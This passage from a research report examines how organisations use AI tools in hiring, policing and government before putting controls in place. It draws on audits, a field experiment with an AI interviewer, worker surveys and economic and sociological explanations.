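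The law was much less specific about accuracy. Vendors set their own targets, and Simmons & Simmons' *AI in recruitment*, a law firm's summary, notes that there seemed to be no standard measure or threshold. One vendor launched its tool without a planned accuracy test, on the basis that it was "at least better than random". The ICO tolerated this because the tool gave only indicative grades in limited areas, and recruiters were trained and could change the grades. The ICO said the same standard would usually break data protection law if the software made decisions without human intervention. So whether such a tool is lawful depends partly on how recruiters use it, which the vendor may not know.

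The most confusion was over who was responsible for compliance. Data protection law distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which only follows a controller's instructions. Several vendors called themselves processors when they were controllers, for example because they used data from every client's applicants to train one central model. Some tried to pass all responsibility for compliance to the recruiters, usually under vague contracts. A recruiter may then assume that the vendor has checked the tool when the contract makes that the recruiter's job. The ICO told vendors and recruiters to write down who does what, and told recruiters to ask vendors for evidence of bias testing before using a tool.

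The ICO's statements differ on whether the companies implemented its recommendations. Its press release, ICO (2024), says that it followed up and confirmed that they had. The full report says that it followed up with certain organisations that still had significant risks, and that these had done work "towards implementing" the recommendations. The report is more detailed and probably more reliable. In June 2025 the ICO promised in its AI and biometrics strategy to look at large employers and recruitment platforms too, where the effect on applicants would show up.

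### An AI interviewer that did not decide

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested a hiring tool under fairly strict limits with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company that hires customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. Between March and June 2025, the company received 70,884 applications for 48 job postings. The researchers randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible applications to an interview with a human recruiter (13,557), an interview with an AI voice agent (40,103), or a choice between the two (13,396).

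The agent telephoned applicants, said at the start that it was an AI, and told them that a person would make the decision. It followed the same interview guide as the recruiters, with up to 14 topics, and could ask follow-up questions, but it did not score or rank applicants. Applicants then took a standardised test of English and analytical skills. A recruiter reviewed the interview and test results and decided whether to make an offer.

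| Share of all applications in the group | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed a month later | 4.62% | 5.42% |

All three differences are statistically significant. The company's recruiters had mostly expected the AI interviews to be worse. The agent covered a median of nine topics, compared with five for human recruiters, who were more likely to cut an interview short. A newer version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), also reports that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

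Given the choice, 78% of applicants picked the AI, perhaps because they could have that interview whenever they liked. In the survey, 3.3% of those interviewed by the AI said they felt discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a person. Only 14% of the applicants who received the survey completed it, so the 6.0% figure is based on about 20 people. About 5% of the AI's interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI, and the system failed in 7%.

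When recruiters reviewed AI interviews, they gave their interview score less weight, and the language test more, than when they had done the interview themselves. This review took time. Among people hired after telephone interviews, the median wait between first contact and decision was 6.7 days with the AI and 2.6 days with a human interviewer. The whole process took a median of 22 days instead of 19. An employer that bought the agent for speed would be tempted to drop the review.

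The experiment does not show that the limits produced the good results, because there was no group in which the AI made the decisions. It also provides little evidence about ranking tools. The company always had vacancies, so recruiters compared each person with a fixed standard. When 500 people compete for one job, moving one person up the list moves another down. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study finished. The researchers had registered the study in advance, and the company played no part in the analysis.

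The same process also used a second, much simpler tool. People who applied online received an automatic "engagement score", which rose if, for example, they had given valid contact details, opened the company's messages or answered "Yes" to them. The score had nothing to do with ability to do the job, but the company did not contact applicants below a threshold, so they never reached the AI, the test or a recruiter. A company can control its newest tool carefully while an older filter rejects people before they get to it.

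### Rejections that nobody investigates

In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), a survey experiment with 1,919 people, about 75% said an AI had evaluated them before, 12.5% said it had not, and 12.6% were not sure. Even those who said yes or no may have been guessing. In the Workday case, the plaintiffs described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Workday takes this as evidence that its features did not cause the rejections. The similarity also shows that applicants cannot tell from the outcome whether software was involved.

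Employers are also poorly placed to notice bias in a hiring tool. They see how the people they hire perform, and if those people do well, they have little reason to question the tool. Vendors that say they have tested for bias have usually tested the scores, and an employer may not realise that its own cut-off also affects whether the outcome is biased. Workday argues in its defence that recruiters make the decisions, but recruiters may rely heavily on the ranking, and in experiments reviewers have often followed biased recommendations.

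Rejected applicants have little reason to complain, either, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected. A wrongful arrest leads to a court date, and a suspended payment leaves a family short of money by the end of the week, but a single rejection is ordinary. The man who brought the Workday case had more than 100 rejections, and even he needed a court order to reach others in the same position.

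Telling applicants that an employer uses an AI tool would help somewhat, though it would not show them whether the tool was wrong. New York City already requires employers to give notice and commission bias audits for some tools. The EU's AI Act classes recruitment tools as high-risk and will require employers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, but that duty does not start until December 2027.

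### Arbitrary but unbiased

Discrimination law covers only some of the ways a hiring tool can treat people badly. It covers iTutorGroup's alleged age filter and would probably have covered Amazon's model. It may cover Workday's features if they screen out older or disabled people more often without a good reason. But in most of the United States, an employer may reject someone for almost any reason, good or bad, that is unrelated to a protected characteristic.

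Suppose a tool misreads CVs laid out in two columns and ranks them last. If applicants of each sex and age group use that layout equally often, the tool can pass bias tests for sex and age while rejecting good applicants because of their CV's layout. AI interviews could go wrong in similar ways. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of the research, warns that a fluent conversation may include irrelevant questions or reward a way of speaking unrelated to the job. There is little evidence on how often this happens. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026) tested how stable automated interview decisions are, but it used synthetic answers, not real applicants.

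An arbitrary fault does more damage when many employers share it. If each tool has an even chance of wrongly rejecting a particular person, the chance that ten employers all reject them is about one in a thousand when the employers use unrelated tools, but one in two when they all use the same model in the same way. The ICO found that most of the vendors it audited had trained a single model and supplied it to every client. Workday says that its customers' settings vary, which would reduce this effect. Human recruiters can share prejudices too, but they usually make different mistakes from one office to the next.

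British and European applicants have some protection, because data protection law requires accuracy and fairness for everyone. The rule against decisions based solely on automated processing could also protect them. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning might apply to a CV ranking when nobody reads past the top 50, though an applicant would first have to find out that this had happened.

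An employer could find such faults without waiting for a lawsuit. In the example of 500 applicants, a recruiter could read 50 of the 450 unread applications, chosen at random. At five minutes each, this would take about four hours, and she would expect to find around nine people who could do the job well, whom she could then interview. The other 71 suitable people would still miss out on this vacancy, but the employer would know it was losing them and could start choosing part of each shortlist from below the top of the ranking.

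## Audits and surveys of how common ungoverned use is

Most of the cases so far came to light because something went wrong or somebody complained. They show what can happen when an organisation uses a tool without controls, but not how many organisations do so. Audits and surveys come closer to showing this. Auditors compare several agencies or tools with a written standard, and pollsters ask workers what rules and training they have. Auditors have found missing controls in nearly every government they have examined, often in agencies whose own rules require them. But nobody has measured what share of all AI tools in use lack controls, and the existing figures do not combine into an overall estimate.

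### Facial recognition in US federal agencies

For *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021), GAO, the US government's audit office, surveyed 42 federal agencies that employ law enforcement officers. Twenty owned a facial recognition system or used somebody else's. Fourteen used the technology in criminal investigations, and all fourteen used systems owned outside the federal government, such as by a state or a private company. Only one of them knew which outside systems its staff were using. The other thirteen could hardly have trained their staff to use those systems or checked the results.

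GAO's 2023 audit of seven agencies, which drew on training records and interviews, found that they had made about 60,000 facial recognition searches without requiring any training. By April 2023, two of the seven had begun to require it. Only three had guidance on civil rights and civil liberties specific to facial recognition.

GAO chose the seven agencies partly for the number of facial recognition systems they used, so they may not resemble agencies that use the technology occasionally. The 60,000 figure is a count of searches, and an untrained person can still run a search correctly.

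GAO follows up on its recommendations for years, and seven of the ten from its 2023 audit are now closed. The FBI requires training. Since June 2024, the investigations branch of Immigration and Customs Enforcement has given accounts on Clearview AI, a commercial service, only to trained staff, and it reviews the list of account holders every year. Customs and Border Protection let its two services expire, told staff to stop using such services, and built a training course for anyone who uses one in future. The three open recommendations all concern privacy requirements that the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security have not yet met.

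Progress on the 2021 recommendations was slower. GAO had asked thirteen agencies to track which outside systems their staff used and then assess the risks.

| Agency | Set up tracking | Assessed the risks |
|---|---|---|
| Secret Service | By March 2022 | September 2024 |
| Customs and Border Protection | June 2022 | November 2024 |
| FBI | August 2022 | By June 2025 |
| Fish and Wildlife Service | January 2022 | Stopped using the technology |
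| Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives | Not by March 2026 | Not by March 2026 |
| Drug Enforcement Administration | Not by March 2026 | Not by March 2026 |

The last two agencies belong to the Justice Department. The department's interim policy of December 2023 requires them to track these systems, but both told GAO that the final version was on hold and that they were waiting for it before writing their own rules. GAO had closed one of its 2023 recommendations because the department issued the interim policy. This was correct, since GAO had asked only for a plan to issue a policy, but a count of closed recommendations can therefore overstate how much has changed for the people running searches.

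### Five British police forces

On 18 August 2026 the ICO, the British data protection regulator, published findings from its audits of facial recognition at five police forces in England and Wales. It made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. The regulator wanted clearer senior oversight, better training, staff who understood their responsibilities, and fuller records of whose data the forces used and shared. It also asked the forces to check for accuracy and bias and to make sure the images they search come from appropriate sources. The ICO's Emily Keaney described "inconsistencies in data protection compliance", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*.

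A year earlier, the ICO's *South Wales Police and Gwent Police Data protection audit report* (2025) was much more favourable, giving the two Welsh forces its top rating, "high" assurance, for both live and retrospective facial recognition. It made 17 recommendations, none of them urgent. The main weaknesses were in paperwork, such as documents without proper version numbers and inconsistent records of how long the forces keep data. The auditors also found that the forces assess every retrospective search afterwards and report the statistics to oversight meetings, which few of the organisations described so far have done with any tool.

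The *Bridges* ruling against South Wales Police five years earlier probably explains some of the improvement, though the force has also used the technology for longer than most forces and has had more time to organise itself.

If the 107 recommendations include these 17, the other three forces averaged 30 each, compared with 8.5 each for the two Welsh forces. This comparison is rough because the ICO tailors each audit to the force, and it warns against comparing the Welsh report with others. At Leicestershire Police, for example, it examined only retrospective searches because the force was not using live facial recognition at the time. The totals also give a recommendation to fix version numbers the same weight as one to test for bias.

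The Welsh forces agreed to the audit and its scope, although the ICO has the power to compel one. ICO staff read policies, interviewed selected employees, inspected selected records and watched demonstrations. These methods are a sound way to find out whether a force has procedures and keeps records, but they are less suited to finding out how an officer treats someone the software has misidentified, as happened to Shaun Thompson. The ICO cautions that its ratings may not be a comprehensive assessment of compliance.

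Essex Police had already paused live facial recognition over possible accuracy and bias risks when the ICO came to audit it. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the pause followed an academic study, which found that the system was significantly more likely to identify Black people than people of other ethnic groups. Essex therefore had two controls that many organisations lack, because somebody tested the tool in use and somebody had the authority to stop it. At least 13 forces had used live facial recognition by then, and the audits provide no direct evidence about the ones the ICO did not visit.

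### The Pentagon's 378 known uses

Auditors can at least list the agencies likely to use facial recognition. Auditing everything an organisation calls AI is harder, because the organisation may not have a full list of its uses. Officials told GAO that the US Department of Defense had 378 reported uses of AI in February 2026 and that the real number was probably higher.

For GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, the auditors examined "Responsible AI", the department's programme for making AI safe and trustworthy. They surveyed ten parts of the department in the summer of 2025, including the Army, the Navy and Cyber Command, and asked each about one use of AI. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main answers:

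- Four said that no requirements for their chosen use matched the programme's principles.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment. The other seven said that someone would.
- Four had not identified any operational risks.
- Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance, or begun to.

GAO acknowledges that answers about ten hand-picked uses cannot represent all 378. Some of the systems may also have been too early in development for anyone to have decided how to monitor them. Still, each part of the department chose the use it described to the auditors, and probably did not choose its worst.

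Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) summarises GAO's findings about the central programme, which do not depend on the sample. The programme's coordinating council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, because officials had other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department said they had problems during those months that the council could have helped with. The office that runs the programme had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest while the department reorganised it. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were unfinished.

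Meanwhile, the department was pressing its staff to use more AI. In June it claimed a 1,775% increase in use, though fewer than half of its people had adopted the technology (Rogelberg, 2026, *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*). A January 2026 strategy also called for AI models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Under that rule, a supplier cannot hold the department to a use policy stricter than the law. The department can still write its own policies, and the survey suggests most of it has started, but with seven posts empty it has few people to check whether anyone follows them.

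### The US tax agency and its inventory

The Internal Revenue Service's (IRS) written AI policy looks thorough. It calls for officials to track every use centrally, arrange independent reviews of all high-impact uses, and measure how those systems perform over time. The US government labels a use "high-impact" if it can seriously affect people's rights or safety.

In September 2026 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) reported on how the IRS manages the risks of AI. Only one of five AI use cases had documents showing how staff had tested the data (Bracken, 2026, *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*). IRS managers said their staff had checked the data but admitted that they had not made recording the checks a priority. The IRS may therefore have done better work than its files suggest, but without records, an employee who inherits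 one of these systems cannot repeat the checks, and an inspector cannot tell whether they were done carefully. In some cases the IRS had also not yet assessed the risks (Cohn, 2026, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*). It promised to finish impact assessments for its high-impact systems by November 2026.

Five cases support only a weak estimate. If TIGTA had drawn them at random from the agency's hundreds of uses, the 95% confidence interval for the share without testing documents would run from 28% to 99%. That range reflects only the small sample size, not any bias in how the inspectors selected the cases.

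Other audits of the IRS found similar problems. GAO found that over a quarter of the entries in the agency's AI inventory did not explain how the use would benefit the agency. The inventory also left out several AI tools that officials said the IRS had contracted for to help build criminal cases. In July 2026, TIGTA reported that the agency's data on its taxpayer chatbots were too unreliable to show whether the chatbots work well (Bramwell, 2026, *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?*).

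The Small Business Administration had made less progress. In September 2026 its inspector general found that it had not finished an AI strategy, had no policy on generative AI, and had never convened its AI governance board. It had also left off its inventory a pilot with Palantir to detect fraud in pandemic loans. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that managers told the inspectors the pilot was not high-impact, although the model could flag people's loans as fraudulent, and that the inspectors disagreed. An agency that may classify its own tools has a reason to choose the label with fewer duties, and any count of "high-impact uses without controls" leaves out tools it has labeled otherwise.

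The division between lawful and governed use is less clear for these US agencies, because a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget requires them to apply controls. The memorandum binds agencies but generally gives the public no rights to enforce in court. A business owner whose loan the model wrongly flagged could not win a case by showing that the governance board had never met.

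### National audits in the Netherlands and Australia

The Netherlands Court of Audit has both audited individual algorithms and surveyed public bodies about their AI systems. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) found that three of the nine algorithms it examined in detail met all the court's basic requirements. The other six had problems including weak control over performance and a risk of bias. *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) surveyed 70 public bodies, which reported 433 AI systems. The bodies had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems, and about 5% of the 433 appeared in the public algorithm register.

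The second audit is the closest thing here to a national rate, because it covered ordinary systems as well as controversial ones. But it depends on what the 70 bodies chose to report, and some of the 433 may have been so minor or experimental that a missing assessment hardly mattered. A risk assessment also comes before the five controls, so a body that has done one may still have no training or monitoring.

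In *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025), the Australian National Audit Office examined all of one agency's AI use. It counted 43 AI models in use in May 2024, about three-quarters of which had no completed data ethics assessment. The auditors rated the tax office's arrangements "partly effective". Like the IRS, the tax office had rules but had not kept up with them.

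Auditors usually concentrate on tools that could hurt people. This is sensible, but it skews estimates of how common ungoverned use is, in a direction that is hard to predict. Suppose an agency has 20 risky tools, 10 of them without controls, and 80 harmless ones, 60 of them without controls. An auditor who checks only the risky tools will report that 50% lack controls, when the figure for the whole agency is 70%. If the agency had controlled its harmless tools better than its risky ones, the audit would overstate the figure. How an audit comes about can also skew its results. The companies in the ICO's recruitment-tool audits had agreed to take part, whereas the Los Angeles police review followed public complaints.

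### What workers say about their employers' rules

Audits mostly cover tools that an organisation deliberately bought or built. Staff also use general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, often without asking anyone, and evidence of this use comes mainly from surveys.

The largest survey is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, in partnership with KPMG, a consulting firm that sells advice on AI. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Among employees, 58% said they regularly used AI at work. Only 40% said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI, and 47% said they had received any AI training. Almost half admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules, including by putting sensitive company information into free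 public tools. Two-thirds said they had relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and 56% said AI had led them to make mistakes in their work.

American figures are lower. Gallup's *AI Use at Work Has Nearly Doubled in Two Years* (2025) found that 40% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and that 30% said their employer had guidelines or a formal policy. In October 2024, the Pew Research Center asked American workers about training over the previous 12 months. About half had received training, and a quarter of those said it had covered AI, or roughly one worker in eight overall. This does not contradict the Melbourne survey's training figure, because Pew asked about a single year and the Melbourne survey included many emerging economies, where people report using AI at work more.

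Public servants may be no better informed than other workers. In 2023, Bright and colleagues surveyed 938 people in British education, health care, social work and emergency services for *Generative AI is already widespread in the public sector* (2024). About 22% were using generative AI at work, and 32% thought their workplace gave clear guidance on it. Many employers have written policies since, so the share reporting clear guidance is probably higher now, but the number of users has also risen.

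Staff surveys can understate how many employers have an AI policy, because some employees do not know that one exists. If a company publishes its policy on a web page and only 400 of its 1,000 staff know about it, a survey will find that 40% of staff report having a policy, while an auditor who asks for the document will record that the company has one. The survey is the better measure of governed use, which depends on what happens in practice.

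Surveys are less reliable on rule-breaking. People who paste confidential files into a chatbot have a reason to deny it, so the Melbourne figure may be too low. It also groups together very different acts, such as using a banned tool to tidy up an email and uploading a customer database. In the same survey, 57% said they hid their use of AI and presented its work as their own. If that is right, most managers cannot say how much of this use goes on.

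### A football match that never took place

In October 2025 a safety group in Birmingham decided to bar supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa in November. It acted on advice from West Midlands Police, whose intelligence report mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and the London club West Ham that was never played. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, at first told MPs on the Home Affairs Committee that the force had not used AI. In January 2026 he wrote to correct this, explaining that the reference to the match had come from Microsoft Copilot.

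Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, reviewed the force's evidence for the government that month. He concluded that officers had shown confirmation bias by looking for material that supported a ban, and he found several inaccuracies, including the invented match. Guildford retired within days.

British law does not forbid police officers from looking things up with an AI assistant. Whatever the force's written rules on Copilot, nobody checked the match against a list of results, which would have taken a minute or two. Nor did the force keep a record that would have told its chief constable where the claim came from. A check would probably have kept the false match from reaching the safety group, and a record could have let the force withdraw it quickly. The supporters might still have lost their tickets, because on Cooke's account the force was already inclined towards a ban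 and had other arguments for it, some of them also wrong.

The case also shows that questionnaires can miss ungoverned use, because the people answering may not know which tools their staff use. If someone had asked the chief constable in December 2025 whether his force used AI to prepare its advice on the match, he would have confidently given the wrong answer. In 2021, thirteen federal agencies also did not know which facial recognition systems their staff were using, but they acknowledged this.

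Computer records offer a way round this. TIGTA's *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated* (2024) recommended that the IRS search its internet traffic logs for visits to outside generative AI sites and block further access, and the agency agreed. Logs don't depend on anyone's memory or honesty, and they cover everyone on the network. But they miss staff who use their own phones, and they don't show whether a visitor to a site asked for a recipe or shared a taxpayer's file. They would be little use for detecting misuse of an assistant that the employer provides, because nearly every visit would be legitimate. The employer would have to look at what people asked and what they did with the answers.

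### Counting people instead of controls

These audits and surveys mostly count missing rules, training and documents, and rarely establish how many people were harmed as a result. If one in a thousand of the 60,000 searches run without training led officers to pursue the wrong person, that would be 60 people, and at one in a hundred it would be 600. Choosing between these figures would require following up the searches, and an agency that could not say how many searches its staff had run was unlikely to know what they led to.

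The Melbourne survey asks about mistakes, but it captures only those that workers noticed and were willing to mention. It also does not distinguish a wrong date in a slide from a false accusation in a police report. Workers who never check the output will notice fewer of its errors, so the most careless workers could report the fewest mistakes.

In Britain, HMRC could count most of its mistaken child benefit suspensions because it had a list of everyone it had suspended, and the families had a strong reason to reply. This suggests that better audits of facial recognition would need a similar list of searches and would have to trace what happened to the person named in each possible match.

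## Why organisations deploy tools before governing them

No single cause explains the cases so far. The best-documented cause is how organisations acquire AI, because staff who buy it have described how tools arrive without review. There is also good evidence that companies give governance less time and money than product launches. Auditors have often found that nobody was in charge of a tool's use, though they rarely establish that this caused harm. Two older theories, one about who bears the consequences of mistakes and one about rules adopted for show, fit many cases, but researchers have mostly tested them on other subjects. Some police leaders defend deploying tools before governing them as the right choice.

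### Who pays for mistakes

Suppose an agency's new tool would cause £2 million of harm to people outside the agency, and the five controls would prevent all of it for £200,000. The benefit to society would be ten times the cost. But the agency has only a 3% chance of paying for the harm, so its own expected cost without the controls is £60,000. If it looks only at its budget, it will skip the controls and save an expected £140,000.

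The controls are worth buying, from the agency's point of view, only if

q × r × H > C

where q is the chance that it pays for the harm, r the share of the harm that the controls prevent, H the harm and C the cost of the controls. Here the break-even chance is 10%, or 20% if the controls only halve the harm. With a 3% chance of paying, a court would have to award more than £6.6 million, over three times the actual harm, to make full controls worthwhile.

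Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, argued that someone whose activity might cause an accident takes too little care if victims may not sue or if the harm exceeds what that person could pay. He noted that victims may not sue when harm is hard to trace or spread among many people, which describes rejected job applicants well. He concluded that a regulator's minimum standard works better than lawsuits when these problems are severe, and that it is best to have both when they are milder, because a regulator doesn't know how risky each organisation is and has to set one standard for all.

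In several cases, an organisation's mistakes cost it little or initially brought in money. By April 2026, HMRC had paid only £3,200 in compensation for wrongly suspending child benefit, and Michigan's unemployment agency collected penalties from falsely accused people years before the state settled with them.

In public bodies, the officials who skip the controls seldom pay the damages. *How Governments Pay*, a study of 100 US jurisdictions, found that half of the law enforcement agencies contributed something towards lawsuits against them. Some paid millions from their own budgets with little effect, because of how their city or county set those budgets. Some small agencies paid nothing but could have closed if their insurer had raised premiums or withdrawn cover. In Minneapolis, according to LPE Project's *Who Should Pay for Police Misconduct*, average annual payouts for police misconduct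 from 2003 to 2019 equalled 0.14% of the city's 2020 budget. The chance of a payout therefore matters less than whether it would affect the people who decide on controls.

Nobody appears to have tested whether deployers that are more likely to be penalised adopt more controls. The nearest evidence is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of people working on AI in companies. More than 120 of the studies mentioned that companies often give work on fairness, safety and similar concerns lower priority than other AI development. Staff who wanted more resources for this work often cited existing or expected regulation to persuade their managers, which suggests that managers weigh the cost of being caught. But most of the studies were based on interviews, and only two included controlled experiments. People whose job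 is to make AI responsible also have a reason to say that their employer underfunds it.

The theory does not easily explain Amsterdam, which spent more than €500,000 on a carefully controlled welfare model without a lawsuit forcing it to. Its officials may have feared another childcare benefits scandal, and the formula leaves out that kind of political damage.

### Rules adopted for show

The incentive argument explains missing controls better than it explains controls that exist only on paper. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), Meyer and Rowan, two sociologists at Stanford, asked why so many organisations have official structures that bear little relation to their daily work.

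1. People come to see certain structures, such as a personnel department or a research unit, as signs of a properly run organisation.
2. Organisations adopt these structures because they bring legitimacy and resources, whether or not they improve the work.
3. The official rules are general and often fit particular cases badly.
4. Enforcing the rules strictly would expose the bad fit, so managers leave staff to sort things out informally and avoid inspecting the results.

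Meyer and Rowan called this separation of structure from work "decoupling". They expected it mostly where results are hard to judge, as in schools, hospitals and government. Their example was hospitals that try to ignore their cure rates. They did not think decoupling was necessarily dishonest, because staff may sincerely believe in the structures and work hard to make things turn out well.

Avon and Somerset's ethics group, which had never met, fits this account, as does the bias test that Rotterdam's programmers wrote but nobody ran. However, the seven US agencies that used facial recognition did not have even a symbolic training requirement. This is consistent with the theory if nobody yet expected such a rule, but that assumption makes it hard to find a case that would count against the theory.

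A committee may also fail to meet for more ordinary reasons. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers working with generative AI, points out that principles and practice can diverge because staff have unclear roles, too few resources and conflicting incentives. The Pentagon's Responsible AI office, with three of its ten posts filled, looks more like an example of this than an attempt to impress anyone. Extra staff would help an understaffed office but do little for one that its managers never meant to use.

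Courts can make symbolic rules more valuable. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) analysed a random sample of 1,024 US federal opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly inferred that an employer had not discriminated from the mere existence of structures such as grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies. They were most likely to do so when the person suing had little power, or when the case depended on things inside the organisation that a judge could not observe. Employers had thus helped define what counted as obeying the law.

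If the agency in the earlier example wrote a policy for £10,000 and ignored it, and having the document cut its chance of paying from 3% to 1%, its expected cost would fall from £60,000 to £30,000, including the price of the policy. Real controls would still cost £200,000. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) calls this outcome "proxy compliance" and models it as the natural result when visible signals cost less than real protection and enforcement depends on evidence that outsiders can check.

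Edelman's evidence is strong for employment law up to 1999, but applying it to AI is an analogy. The 2026 ruling on the Met's facial recognition is only partly similar. The judges upheld a written policy without examining how officers followed it, but they did not infer that officers behaved well because the policy was good.

*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) goes further, proposing that more regulation produces more committees, frameworks and audit procedures without a matching increase in control. This is only a hypothesis, and there is some evidence against it. The FBI and other agencies put real controls in place after GAO's audits of facial recognition. However, GAO had followed up on its recommendations for years, which is more than most regulators do.

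### Policy bought with the software

*Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) argues that an agency can make policy by buying software without noticing. Somebody has to choose what the software predicts, which data it learns from, and whether to risk more false positives or more missed cases. In the earlier welfare example, whoever set the tool to flag 5% of honest claims decided that 4,950 honest people would come under suspicion. If an American agency made that choice as a matter of policy, it would be expected under administrative law to give reasons and hear from the public. But purchasing law is mostly about price, competition and fairness to bidders, and generally only a losing bidder can challenge the decision.

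Mulligan and Bamberger's main example is COMPAS, software that Wisconsin courts used in sentencing to estimate the risk that a defendant would offend again. A defendant named Loomis appealed as far as the state's supreme court, and the judges still could not establish how the software took account of gender. Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence that the state had ever discussed the question. They also cite a study in which researchers requested records on six algorithmic programmes from 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction could supply both the algorithm and substantial detail about its development, and most had no record of what problem the software was supposed to solve. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat such purchases as policymaking, although The Regulatory Review's *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis* notes that not every technology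 purchase needs this.

Better purchasing rules help only if staff use them. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. In a full purchase, a city publishes its requirements, scores the bids and negotiates a contract, and someone can ask about accuracy or training at each stage. The researchers concluded that cities acquire most AI in other ways.

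| Route | Why it may escape review |
|---|---|
| Free or cheap service | The price is below the threshold for a formal purchase, so an employee can sign up alone |
| Donation | The city pays nothing, so there is no competition between bidders |
| Another government's contract | The city adopts the existing terms, often without renegotiating them |
| New feature in software the city already uses | The vendor adds AI under the current contract |

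A procurement director told the researchers that spending thresholds exist to sort projects by risk. But a free AI tool can do as much damage as an expensive one. One official described an employee who used a free transcription service that could have passed residents' information to the vendor. Palantir, a data analysis company, once gave New Orleans its predictive policing software as a "philanthropic gift". Staff in several cities struggled to switch off AI features that vendors had built into essential software.

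The researchers found their interviewees through personal contacts, and the sample leaned towards large cities, so it cannot show what share of all city AI skips review. One city built its AI review into its online purchasing system, and an analyst there was fairly confident of catching any AI tool. In another, an IT director had little way of seeing what departments bought below the threshold. The two cities may differ in other ways, but this comparison is more direct evidence of a cause than most of the cases offer.

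Grants are also a plausible cause, though there is less evidence for this. Federal grants paid for Chicago's risk model, but the department never evaluated the later versions. In Britain, chief officers have chosen most police AI projects and paid for them from their core budgets, according to the government factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026). Since the 2024 election the Home Office has added more than £50 million in grants for specific projects. It now plans to invest £140 million over three years, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Launch of PoliceAI* (2026), including money for 40 more live facial recognition units, which would triple capacity. A force that receives a camera van still has to fund training and monitoring after the grant ends. But £75 million of the £140 million goes to PoliceAI, a new national centre whose work includes testing tools,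 so grants can pay for controls too.

Generative AI can spread before anyone writes a policy. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 senior technical staff. One worked at a national government's digital service where about 94% of developers used generative AI every day, and he compared the situation to the "wild west". Even so, his team had already ruled that the language model must never see citizens' raw personal data, and masked the data to enforce this. A technical limit like this may be quicker to introduce than a full policy.

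Procurement cannot explain everything. Robodebt, LASER's points and HMRC's child benefit exercise did not depend on an algorithm bought from a vendor.

### Nobody in charge of the use

Before an organisation deploys a tool, lawyers decide whether it may be used, purchasing staff check the price, and technical staff make sure it runs securely. All of them can do their jobs well without anybody deciding what a caseworker should do when a claimant gets a high score. The lawyers who approved the warning on the LASER bulletins did not decide how divisions ran the programme, and the board that cleared HMRC's data sharing did not oversee how HMRC treated claimants.

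Responsibility is also divided between the organisation and its vendor. Seven of the city employees interviewed by Johnson and colleagues thought that vendors should monitor performance, but vendors often supplied no evaluations once a tool was in use. Staff checking one city's gunshot detection system had to invent their own measures. Vendors have little reason to volunteer bad results. The ICO found similar confusion about responsibility among suppliers of recruitment tools. Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?* lists as an open question who in a local government has both the capacity and the leverage to manage these risks.

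Specialists may also fail to understand each other. According to Deng and colleagues, engineers in many studies struggled to explain fairness tests to managers and compliance staff, who struggled to translate policies into instructions engineers could follow.

The audits may overstate the support for this explanation. Auditors look for a named owner because their standards call for one, and they mostly examine programmes that are large, risky or already in trouble. Programmes that went well may lack an owner just as often. The interviews offer a better test. In one city that required approval from AI reviewers, a vendor told an IT director that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary, and she refused the purchase. In other cities the reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead although the vendors had not met their standards. An owner seems to make little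 difference without the power to refuse, and Robodebt showed that even this power is not enough if officials don't want to use it.

### The case for deploying first

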